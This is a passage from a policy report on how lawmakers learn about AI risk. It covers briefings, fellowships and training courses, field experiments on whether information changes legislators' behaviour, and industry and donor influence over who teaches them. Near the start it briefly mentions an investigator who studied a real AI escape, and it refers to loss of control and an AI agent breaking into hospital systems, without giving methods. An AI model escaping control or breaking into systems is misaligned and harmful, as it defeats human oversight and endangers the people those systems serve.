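The meeting went ahead with both parties present, according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). Tegmark said afterwards that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, and called for an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. Hinton warned as he left that there was perhaps a year left to set limits on AI, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026), a report for the Greek edition of HuffPost.

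An hour with an investigator who has studied a real escape is probably more useful than a general lecture. An hour can persuade a senator that the problem deserves attention, but with three speakers and a roomful of senators, it leaves little time to explain how evaluations work or why experts disagree. None of the three speakers was an obvious sceptic.

Sanders had already held a public event on the same theme in the spring. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that all four panellists thought prominent warnings about extinction, including Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance, were not overstated. Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. That is a little unfair to Chuck Schumer, who held one of his nine closed forums in 2023 on alignment and "doomsday scenarios", though most of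 the others dealt with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

The House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could make briefings more regular. It has 26 founding members, about 6% of the House, and its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Their announcement lists catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security as the dangers Congress needs to understand, Smalley reported. A separate summary focuses on hacking and warns that AI has greatly reduced the skill an attacker needs.

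The caucus's plan to include members from outside the relevant committees would fill a gap, because every member votes on AI bills but only some regularly hear expert witnesses. Under House rules a caucus can't have its own budget or staff, so the chairs' offices will have to organise the briefings on top of their other work. They have not published a curriculum, and if the caucus meets only when there is a new incident, its members might learn little beyond the details of that incident.

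In Britain, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI systems, began giving similar briefings to individual lawmakers in late 2024. Leticia García Martínez, who led the effort, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70. Just over a third were MPs, about the same share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She held eight more meetings just for lawmakers' staff.

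These meetings were about severe risk, including the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They were also lobbying, since ControlAI asks the people it briefs to back its campaign publicly, whereas Stanford doesn't ask its participants to support a particular bill. A one-to-one meeting lets a lawmaker ask basic questions without embarrassment, which is harder in a hearing or in front of colleagues. Neither kind of training necessarily changes how lawmakers vote.

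### Experts in government offices

A legislator's office can also borrow an expert instead of training its existing staff. TechCongress, an American non-profit, has placed more than 100 technologists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year each. It pays them with money from foundations and other donors, so the office gets their help free. They work on whatever technology issues the office handles, which may include frontier models or children's privacy.

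The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, has a narrower focus on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It places fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, typically for a year or two. While the other programmes teach policymakers about technology, Horizon's fellows already know the technology, so it teaches them how policymaking works before they start. Its early money came largely from Coefficient Giving, and the arrangement has drawn criticism.

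An expert fellow who works full time in an office for a year provides about 2,000 hours of help, compared with about 15 from a boot camp. The fellow can also answer urgent questions, such as whether a draft bill's definition of a frontier model makes sense. But the office may lose that knowledge when the fellowship ends, unless it hires the fellow or colleagues pick some of it up. Because there is no syllabus, how much an office learns about severe risk depends on the fellow's interests and the legislator's priorities.

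The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has a fellowship with "AI safety" in its name that is easy to confuse with these. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) shows that the fellows write policy proposals for the federation, and doesn't describe placements in government offices. (The 3,700 people applied to its wider policy fellowship, not just to the part on AI safety.)

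One of the proposals concerns the classified tests of hacking ability that the White House ordered in 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps write the tests, and its director decides which models are capable enough to need special handling. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days to examine them before anyone else gets early access. Nobody outside the process could notice a mistake by the NSA.

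Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would run the tests and report the results, and the NSA would make the final decision. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money. The suggested budget is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, which is several times what the civilian testing centre gets. An official could learn a good deal from the proposal about how the tests work, but it is advice on a specific decision and would mean little to someone who didn't already know what a frontier model was.

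### How much of it is about severe risk?

The table sorts the programmes by what they are meant to teach. "Not listed" means severe risk isn't in the published outline, although a teacher may have raised it.

| Programme | People | Using AI | How AI works | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British civil service training | Over 400,000 offered it | Main subject | Little | Not a stated aim |
| Congressional Boot Camp | 24 aides in 2026 | Examples from several fields | Yes | At most a small part |
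| Stanford series for US government employees | Over 3,500 enrolled in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Stanford and Apolitical online course | Over 1,700 enrolled by January 2025 | Some | Yes | Not listed |
| Stanford leadership programme | No figure | Main subject | Some | Not listed |
| Stellenbosch training | Over 200 South African MPs | Yes, in Parliament | Yes | Not listed |
| IPU outline | For any parliament | Yes, in parliaments | Yes | Not listed |
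| UNDP course | 15–40 per group | Main subject | Some | Not listed |
| AI Training Act | Federal purchasing and technical staff | Yes | Yes | Permitted but not named |
| Texas law | State and local employees, some elected officials | Main subject | Little | Not listed |
| Sanders briefing | Senators, number unknown | No | Little | Main subject |
| House caucus | 26 founding members | No | Planned | Main subject |
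| ControlAI meetings | Over 70 by May 2025 | No | Little | Main subject |
| TechCongress and Horizon | Usually one expert per office | No fixed syllabus | No fixed syllabus | Depends on the fellow |
| FAS AI safety fellows | They write proposals | No | Some | Main subject |

None of these programmes offers lawmakers a structured course on what could go seriously wrong with AI, how strong the evidence is and what a government might do about it, which is more or less what the training half of the proposal asks for. The programmes with a syllabus, such as a three-day course on AI in general, hardly mention severe risk. Lawmakers can also hear an hour of warnings about severe risk, but the programmes on that subject have no syllabus.

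The imbalance is partly reasonable. Someone who processes pension claims needs to know when a chatbot is likely to be wrong, but doesn't need training on bioweapons. Agencies also pay for training because they want to adopt AI, so the courses focus on adoption. The imbalance matters much more for the few hundred people who draft AI bills, fund the testing centres or would have to respond if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems.

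Filling this gap might not require a new programme or law. The AI Training Act lists discrimination and privacy only as examples of risks, so OMB could add misuse and loss of control to the federal course when it next updates the material. Congressional staff would still need their own course, and Stanford could start by replacing one of its 15 sessions with one on these risks.

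## Does informing lawmakers change what they do?

Several research teams have studied this question with field experiments, which randomly assign people to different treatments in the course of their ordinary work and compare the results. Information sometimes changes what people in government believe and do, but mostly when they give up little by acting on it. Two of the experiments concern AI, but neither focuses on severe risks, so most of the evidence for the training half of the proposal comes from other subjects, such as veterans' benefits and tax collection.

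### Emails about AI

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what gets lawmakers interested in AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, they and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information with a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as one about competition with China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

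Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking a link to the fact sheet or story, or registering for or attending a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff did not measure what anyone learned or how anyone later voted, and staff presumably made some of the clicks.

The 34% increase is relative to the control group, so the number of extra offices that engaged depends on the share of control offices that did. Neither the study's abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's (2024) account for general readers, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, includes that share. In a group of 2,400 offices, stories would have led roughly 25 more to engage if the control share was 3%, raising it to about 4%, and nearly 250 more if it was 30%. The comparison also slightly overstates the treatments'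 effect, since a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting to click on than an organisation's home page.

Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, which is encouraging for anyone planning a course. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions were also more likely to engage, so an open invitation will tend to miss the legislatures that most need help. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

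Researchers often count clicks because email trials are cheap and can be very large. Five Penn State trials on substance use each involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails and counted opens, clicks and replies. In another trial, on child maltreatment, mentioning local economic costs made Democrats, but not Republicans, more likely to open the message. These trials can help someone write a better invitation, but they can't show what happens to the people who accept it.

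### Do politicians believe the evidence?

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, the researchers offered mayors the results of policy evaluations. Mayors were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued large studies more than small ones, but valued studies from rich and poor countries equally, even though a policy that works in a rich country may not work in a Brazilian town.

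For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to show policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of studies on development programmes. Before seeing the results, policymakers expected the programmes to work better than practitioners and researchers did, and were more certain of it, despite knowing less about them. Participants changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad. They also paid little attention to confidence intervals, which show how precise an estimate is.

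In the earlier numerical example, a legislature that fully trusted an unreliable study did worse than one that ignored it. Similarly, a course that teaches officials the latest findings about AI, but not how uncertain those findings are, could lead to worse decisions than no course at all. The preference for good news might also make officials give a reassuring safety test more weight than a worrying one, though nobody has tested that with AI.

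### Briefings about bills

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) tested whether briefings changed legislators' support for bills, rather than just their beliefs, in the lower house of an unnamed American state legislature. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans Caucus met 74 legislators in person, briefed one by phone and briefed another's assistant. Each briefing covered four bills, which Zelizer had chosen at random from a list of 16. The staffer explained the problem, the current law and the cost, and handed over a short research report. For example, one bill would have let students who took military training courses keep a public scholarship for longer, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. The staffer made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

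Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the staffer had explained to them, compared with 8.1% of the others, an increase of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). The briefings produced about 16 extra cosponsorships, a good result for three weeks of one person's work.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though. All the bills were meant to help veterans, a popular group, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' organisations. The legislature had few staff and no veterans committee, having abolished a joint one some years before. The median House member's cosponsorship of veterans' bills then fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. An AI bill in Congress attracts lobbyists on every side, so another hour of information may add less.

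Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer then repeated the briefings, this time adding a citizen advocate as a lobbyist. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) describes this experiment and three others. The same staffer was assigned to brief 29 legislators and the advocate to brief another 24, using the same information. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many members and hosted a public access television show. He met 22 of his 24 legislators but had no detectable effect on their support for the bills. Legislators in the staffer's group were over 10 percentage points more likely to cosponsor than those in the control group. However, the staffer had by chance been assigned a disproportionate share of two bills that were already popular, and adjusting for this reduced the effect to about 4 points.

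The other three experiments took place in a northern state with a full-time legislature, with between 196 and 210 members in each. A college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association, emailed research about funding for higher education and asked members to support it on Twitter. None of the three found an effect. Members who got the research two years running supported the funding 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for members who never got it. (In the last experiment nobody in either group tweeted, so it could hardly have found that the email reduced support, and it is weak evidence that such emails never work.)

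Camp and colleagues also review two earlier studies of lobbying. In 2020, Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. In 2022, Grose and others found that lobbyists could win a legislator's public support by talking to the legislator's staff over dinner, but not in the capitol. Neither study found that policy expertise alone reliably changed what legislators did.

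These null results should lower expectations for the AI emails. Schiff and Schiff showed that legislators' offices will open a fact sheet, but Camp and colleagues sent offices something very similar and found no change in what legislators were willing to say publicly.

Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, favour longer contact. In an experiment published in 2021, they and their colleagues randomly assigned congressional offices to work with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices came to value research more as a way of understanding issues than the control offices did, and their bills used more research language. Crowley and Scott report similar results for substance abuse and human trafficking, and in state legislatures.

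This experiment is the most relevant to Congress, and it measured the text of bills, which is closer to policy than a click. But staff can add a reference to a study after they have already decided what the bill will do. Crowley and Scott try to deal with this by separating specific terms, such as "randomized trial" and "longitudinal study", from vaguer ones. Even a specific term shows only that somebody knew about a study, and a bill that cites a good study may still be a bad idea.

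### From information to policy

In their second Brazilian experiment, Hjort and colleagues looked at what governments did. They invited mayors to a session at a national convention, where they presented research on letters reminding people to pay their taxes and gave attendees a printed summary. Attending made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters 15 to 24 months later. Columbia Business School reports the same effect as a 33% increase, which implies that about 30% of municipalities would have sent the letters anyway.

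A lasting change from one session is impressive, but the policy was very easy to adopt. A reminder letter costs very little, brings in money for the mayor to spend and has no organised opponents. By contrast, rules on frontier models would impose costs on some of the world's richest companies, and voters would find it hard to see any benefit.

Officials in Pakistan received much more training than a single session. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) describes a workshop for about 200 civil servants at the start of their careers, whom the study calls deputy ministers. The government had selected them by examination from about 15,000 candidates. A lottery assigned some of them a textbook on how to tell whether a policy caused an outcome or merely coincided with it, and others a self-help book. Both groups wrote two 1,500-word essays about their book, watched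 a lecture by one of its authors and discussed how to apply it at work. The workshop counted towards their graduation, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150.

Officials who took the course rated quantitative evidence about 50% more highly than the placebo group did. They also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on the academy's ordinary exams in research methods and public policy, which would move an average student ahead of roughly 70–80% of the class.

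About six months after handing out the books, Mehmood and colleagues asked the officials to choose between putting computer labs in a town's schools and treating the pupils for intestinal worms. They suggested the computer labs, so that nobody would choose deworming just to please them. Then they showed everyone a randomised study in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% about 20 years later. The share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80% among trained officials, but untrained officials did not make the same shift. The change among trained officials came entirely from those who had expected a smaller benefit, which is consistent with their responding to the evidence.

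The training also seems to have affected officials' real work a year later. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023), a set of conference slides, reports that trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by randomised evidence, and recommended three times as much money. Their recommendations for other policies did not change.

Effects this large from a book, some essays and a few hours of discussion deserve caution until the experiment is replicated elsewhere. The officials were also new, ambitious and supervised by an academy, so the results may not apply to established lawmakers, such as third-term senators, who have no exam to pass.

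The course halved the officials' willingness to pay for correlational evidence. That may be wise for deworming, but nobody can run a randomised trial of losing control of AI. The evidence on AI risk consists of laboratory tests, incidents such as the Hugging Face hack, and expert opinion. Officials who have learned to trust only randomised trials might dismiss all of it. A course on AI risk would have to teach them to judge weak evidence, which is harder than teaching them to prefer strong evidence.

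### What happened when officials learned about AI

The same three researchers have also tested training on AI itself. In *Training Policymakers in AI*, a plan they registered in 2021, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer proposed to divide 300 Pakistani deputy ministers into three groups of 100. One group would learn about the benefits of AI for policymaking, another about its dangers, and the third would get no training.

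Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, report results from what appears to be a revised version of this design. Workshops on AI made senior officials more willing to adopt it and led them to allocate more money to digitisation. The researchers also exposed some officials, chosen at random, to what they call "AI fairness activism", which reduced both willingness to adopt AI and digitisation funding. On an online platform for citizens, ratings of the officials' efforts rose after the AI workshops, particularly for land disputes, and fell after the activism. The abstract does not give the sizes of these effects.

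This experiment is the closest of these to what the proposal recommends, though it concerned fairness rather than weapons or loss of control. It suggests that officials do act on what they hear about AI's dangers, and that the content of a course largely determines whether they become more or less favourable to AI. Most existing programmes mainly teach people to use AI tools, so they may be making governments keener on AI without making them any better at judging it. A course about dangers could instead put officials off useful software, and the citizens' ratings show that this has drawbacks too.

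### The experiments compared

| Experiment | Who took part | What they received | Attention or beliefs | Bills or policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Over 7,300 US state legislative offices | An email about AI | Engagement up 28% for expert information, 34% for stories | Not measured |
| Vivalt and Coville | Policymakers, practitioners and researchers | Results of development studies | Beliefs moved more on good news | Not measured |
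| Zelizer | 76 state legislators | Briefings by a caucus staffer | Not measured | Cosponsorship up from 8.1% to 13.5% |
| Camp and colleagues, staffer | 29 state legislators and a control group | Briefings by the same staffer | Not measured | Cosponsorship up about 4 points |
| Camp and colleagues, lobbyists | Members of two state legislatures, in four experiments | Briefings or emailed research | Not measured | No effect |
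| Yan | State legislators | A call from an interest group | Not measured | No effect |
| Crowley and Scott | Congressional offices | Work with researchers | Offices valued research more | More research language in bills |
| Hjort and colleagues | Brazilian mayors | Study results, or a session on tax reminders | Beliefs moved towards the findings | Use of reminders up 10 points |
| Mehmood and colleagues, econometrics | About 200 Pakistani officials | A book, essays, a lecture and discussion | Rating of quantitative evidence up 50% | Twice as likely to fund policies with randomised evidence |
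| Mehmood and colleagues, AI | Senior Pakistani officials | AI workshops, fairness activism or both | More willing to adopt AI after workshops, less after activism | Digitisation funding up after workshops, down after activism |

The officials and mayors in the table could mostly act alone on what they had learned. A legislator can't pass a bill alone, and the effects on legislators were correspondingly smaller. None of the experiments found an effect on whether a bill became law.

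### Ignorance or incentives?

Perhaps lawmakers already know enough about AI and do nothing because acting would upset their donors, their voters or their party's leaders. If so, a course would not change what they do. Events in Washington in autumn 2026 seem to support this view.

After the summer's AI incidents, senators from both parties attended Bernie Sanders's briefing, lawmakers announced several safety bills, and House members started their caucus. By the start of December, none of the safety bills had become law, not even the one on the federal testing centre, which had passed its House committee without opposition in June.

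Members of Congress had probably heard more about the dangers of AI than ever before, but they passed no law to address them. A supporter of training could reply that hardly anyone had been trained, since the senators got only an hour and the caucus was small and two weeks old. Many lawmakers also spent much of the autumn campaigning, and three months is a short time to write a complicated law, even for people who want one. The people who came to briefings were likely to be those who already cared, and there is no control group of similar members who heard nothing.

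More training could not easily have removed the main obstacles. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed burdensome rules and largely controls what the House votes on. Members can bypass a Speaker with a discharge petition, but it needs 218 signatures. President Trump, also a sceptic, could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

If a briefing raised support for a bill by the 5.4 points Zelizer found, across all 435 House members, it would add about 23 supporters. That would give a bill with 200 supporters a majority but leave one with 120 far short. This rough estimate is generous because it assumes that briefings work as well on a contested subject as they did on veterans' benefits. Zelizer found that information had the most influence on bills that legislators were already ideologically inclined to support.

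Other research suggests that voters and party matter too. In 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators take their priorities from constituents and national politicians, and especially from politically engaged partisans in their own states. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states have legislated most on AI. Democratic state legislators have also been more likely to vote for AI bills that protect consumers.

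In the New Mexico experiment, legislators already had an incentive to follow local opinion, but many apparently didn't because they didn't know what it was. Ignorance and incentives can both hold a lawmaker back, and removing one obstacle helps only if the other is not too large.

Many offices in Congress may want to act on AI but lack the knowledge to do it. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff increasingly come to him saying, "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI," with no further direction. Training could help these offices. It would do much less for a member who understands the subject and has promised the Speaker not to vote for new rules.

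Timing may also matter. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff write in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan. Lawmakers whose party has no fixed position can change their minds without embarrassment. If the parties harden their positions on AI, the same course will probably achieve less in 2028 than it would have in 2026. Zelizer also found that group discussion seemed to reduce party divisions over which bills to support, which is an argument for teaching Democrats and Republicans together.

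### A trial of whether policy gets better

None of these experiments measured whether policy improved. Hjort and colleagues came closest, because good evidence already showed that reminder letters work, so more letters probably meant better tax collection. In the Pakistani deworming exercise, trained officials moved towards a policy whose long-term benefits economists still argue about. Zelizer counted extra support for bills, some of which may not have been worth their cost. The problem is worse for AI because experts disagree about which laws would help, so researchers who count votes for a safety bill as a success are assuming that the bill is good.

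A fairer test would use work that has right and wrong answers. Suppose a university offers congressional staff a three-day course on AI risk, gets more applicants than it has places, and chooses between them by lottery. Those who lose the lottery take an equally long course on another difficult subject, such as electricity markets, much as the Pakistani placebo group read a self-help book. Six months later, everyone reviews a draft AI bill containing ten planted mistakes. One clause might cover only models that a company sells, although according to its summary the bill also covers models the company uses internally. Another might require a test that doesn't exist. An attached memo would exaggerate some dangers and understate others, so that someone who had only become more frightened or more relaxed would do badly.

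This trial could be small. If untrained staff find three mistakes on average, trained staff find four, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of two, about 63 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stanford's congressional boot camp, with 24 places a year, could train that many in three years.

The researchers would then need to find out whether participants use these skills at work. They could collect every AI bill and amendment that the participants' offices write over the next few years, remove the names, and give the texts to a panel of experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is. The panel would score each text on whether its definitions cover what the sponsor intends, whether the necessary tests exist, whether any agency has the staff to enforce it, and what it would cost. The experts could answer these questions without agreeing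 on whether AI could cause human extinction. Many offices will write no AI bills, so this part of the study would need more participants or more time.

Effects on support for bills are harder to detect. A trial with one bill per legislator would need roughly 510 legislators in each group to detect an increase from 8.1% to 13.5%, and Congress has only 535 members. Zelizer managed with 76 legislators because each faced 16 bills. A trial across state legislatures would have plenty of people, but it would have to account for trained staff sharing what they learned with colleagues in the control group, which would make the course look less effective than it was. Randomising whole chambers would reduce this problem, but there are only 99 state chambers.

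The new House caucus could run a first version cheaply. If more offices want its early briefings than it can fit in, it could assign the places by lottery and then give all of those offices the flawed bill in the spring.

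## Who should teach and advise lawmakers?

Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that sell them or for organisations that want governments to act on AI. Universities have less at stake, but some take donations from those companies, and the foundations that pay for experts in congressional offices may have strong views. Lawmakers will therefore usually learn about AI from people who care what they do about it.

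A lesson can be slanted without containing a false statement, so checking the teacher's facts is not enough. Suppose researchers have run ten studies of a method for catching dangerous models, and it worked in six and failed in four. A company that wants lawmakers to rely on the method can accurately describe just three of the successes, and a campaigner who wants stricter rules can do the same with three of the failures. A pupil who knows there are ten studies will ask about the other seven, but a beginner doesn't know to ask. A beginner also may not know how biased the teacher is, whereas the chamber in the committee model described earlier knew the size of its adviser's bias and could allow for it.

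### AI companies

Companies can teach things that nobody else knows, such as how an unreleased model behaves and which safeguards their engineers tried and abandoned. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) quotes Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advises OpenAI, as saying that policymakers should talk to "the people who actually are doing the stuff". This is good advice for learning how the technology works but worse for deciding what a law should require, because the same people will have to comply with the law.

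OpenAI already teaches some lawmakers. In January 2026, its training arm, OpenAI Academy, held a hands-on session in Mississippi's Capitol for legislators from both parties, according to Future Caucus (2026), whose Mississippi group convened it. The session also covered responsible AI use, a subject in which OpenAI has a commercial interest.

Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the ITI Institute, the non-profit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The aides included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after they returned, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their draft framework, which would stop states from passing new AI regulations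 for three years. The trade association had lobbied for a federal law that overrides state laws.

Four days is too short to write a 269-page draft, so the trip can't explain most of it. The draft would also require outside safety audits of large developers twice a year, although the association has pushed for voluntary standards. But the aides' offices and committees will help decide what happens to the draft, and the aides' most recent lessons came from companies with a stake in the result.

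Some of the teaching is harder to trace to its funders. Two Democratic fundraising consultants founded the Innovative Future Collective, a non-profit that takes aides to Google, Meta, Amazon and Palantir on trips it calls "educational". It doesn't disclose its donors, but Shaw (2026), in *Democrats' Fundraisers Are Also Running AI's Congressional Access Operation*, identified Google and Amazon as two of its donors from the companies' own disclosures. House members and staff need advance written approval for privately paid official travel (House Ethics Committee, 2024), but an approved trip can still present only one side of an argument.

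The companies that teach lawmakers about AI also lobby them. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Such totals are approximate because companies don't have to divide their lobbying costs by subject. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That is three quarters of the most the federal testing centre could receive from Congress for all of fiscal 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent another $5.9 million on all its lobbying that quarter.

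Election spending is larger still. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that hide their donors. The companies don't all want the same laws, and POGO notes that some favour more oversight. Still, a lawmaker being taught by an AI company may also hope for its support, or fear its opposition, at the next election.

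### Advocacy groups

Advocacy groups rarely know as much about unreleased models as companies do, but they will raise problems that companies would rather not discuss. Their bias can also be easier to see, since groups such as ControlAI openly ask lawmakers for support. But they have a reason to choose alarming examples, because they need supporters and donors, who are more likely to help if the danger seems urgent.

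Hearing from opposing groups helps only if the same people hear both. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and other companies funded an event in Washington where executives, officials and members of Congress praised AI. Two days later, the AFL-CIO, a union federation, sponsored a meeting where labour leaders and lawmakers discussed how to fight AI's threat to jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026). A member of Congress who attended both would have heard two strong cases, but most members presumably choose the event they already agree with.

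Think tanks can look more neutral than they are. Witnesses at House hearings fill in a form about possible conflicts of interest, but they can avoid part of it by saying they represent only themselves. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine about foreign policy, found that all eight witnesses from the American Enterprise Institute since 2021 had done this. The institute doesn't disclose its funders. When the magazine reported this, the Senate did not require witnesses to disclose conflicts.

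The groups that track industry money are advocates too. The Campaign Legal Center wants limits on election spending, and POGO wants stricter disclosure rules. Their advocacy is a reason to be wary of their conclusions, but much less of a reason to doubt their lobbying totals, which anyone can check against public filings.

### Universities with industry donors

Universities can offer lawmakers a broader course than a company or campaign would, with teachers who disagree with each other. They can also have rules that protect their independence. For example, Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy* requires the institute to disclose corporate donations and bars donors from dictating research topics or controlling its events. According to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a foundation mainly funded an earlier congressional boot camp, and the institute's policy director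 said his division took no corporate money.

Critics think these rules don't go far enough. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* points out that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson runs a laboratory that has received money from Google. A company that donates can have influence without giving orders, because a professor who hopes for another gift may avoid annoying it.

Companies can also shape a course through the people who speak at it. At the August 2026 boot camp, every evening included a speaker with ties to a large AI company. Brynjolfsson spoke on the first evening, Nvidia's Jensen Huang on the second, and Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, on the third, according to Stanford HAI's booklet. All three were well qualified, and Hennessy is a former president of Stanford. The daytime speakers included people more critical of the industry, such as Deborah Raji, who studies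 how to hold AI developers accountable, and Rob Reich, who co-wrote a book on where big technology companies went wrong.

Even a university that refused all corporate money would have a financial interest in what lawmakers decide. In the same booklet, the organisers tell aides that American leadership in AI requires "sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". They may be right, but that investment would benefit universities, and one of their students was the chief clerk of the committee that writes the Senate's spending bills. Funding both research and training would increase this conflict of interest, because universities could teach lawmakers about AI risks and receive grants to study them.

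### The dispute over donor-funded fellows

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed the fellows. Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules on present harms, such as biased or inaccurate systems.

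Some critics also saw a commercial motive. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* suggested that companies were using donations to stoke fears of AI and win laws that would increase their profits. Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. These financial ties were real, but Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk for years before ChatGPT made the industry rich, so the fears weren't obviously a pretext.

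Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows have varied views, and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This balance doesn't really address the critics' concern that fellows in both parties might share one view of AI. It is more reassuring that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

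That December, Bordelon found that AI companies were helping to pay for fellows too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed six AI specialists in Senate offices. Mundie had suggested the programme to AAAS's chief executive at a dinner in July and helped to raise the money. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of it, and Horizon gave $150,000. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices. Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who were both working on AI legislation, had fellows from both the Horizon and AAAS programmes, so people worried about AI and companies selling it were both helping to fund staff in their offices.

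The argument returned in 2025, when Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. The complaint had partly reversed since 2023, when critics worried that fellows would distract Congress from restraining technology companies. This time the concern was about a bill that would restrict Nvidia's sales.

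None of these reports shows that a fellow changed a bill on a donor's instructions. That would be hard to prove, and a donor who funds people with similar concerns doesn't need to give instructions. The influence may also last. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends donating to Horizon, every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Supporters consider this a success, but critics think it creates a permanent network.

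Congress has conflict-of-interest rules for fellows, but they work poorly when a donor is promoting a cause. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows funded mainly by one company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interest. Elsewhere, the same guidance applies the ban to any fellowship with an outside funder. If "interest" includes a cause, a fellow paid by an AI safety donor can't work on AI safety, the subject the office wants help with. If it means only a financial interest, the rule hardly limits such donors.

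The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a scientist, paid by a drug company, who may join a committee's staff but may not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. It is much less clear what would count as a benefit to a foundation that wants Congress to take AI more seriously. The manual also acknowledges that the House can't technically enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ.

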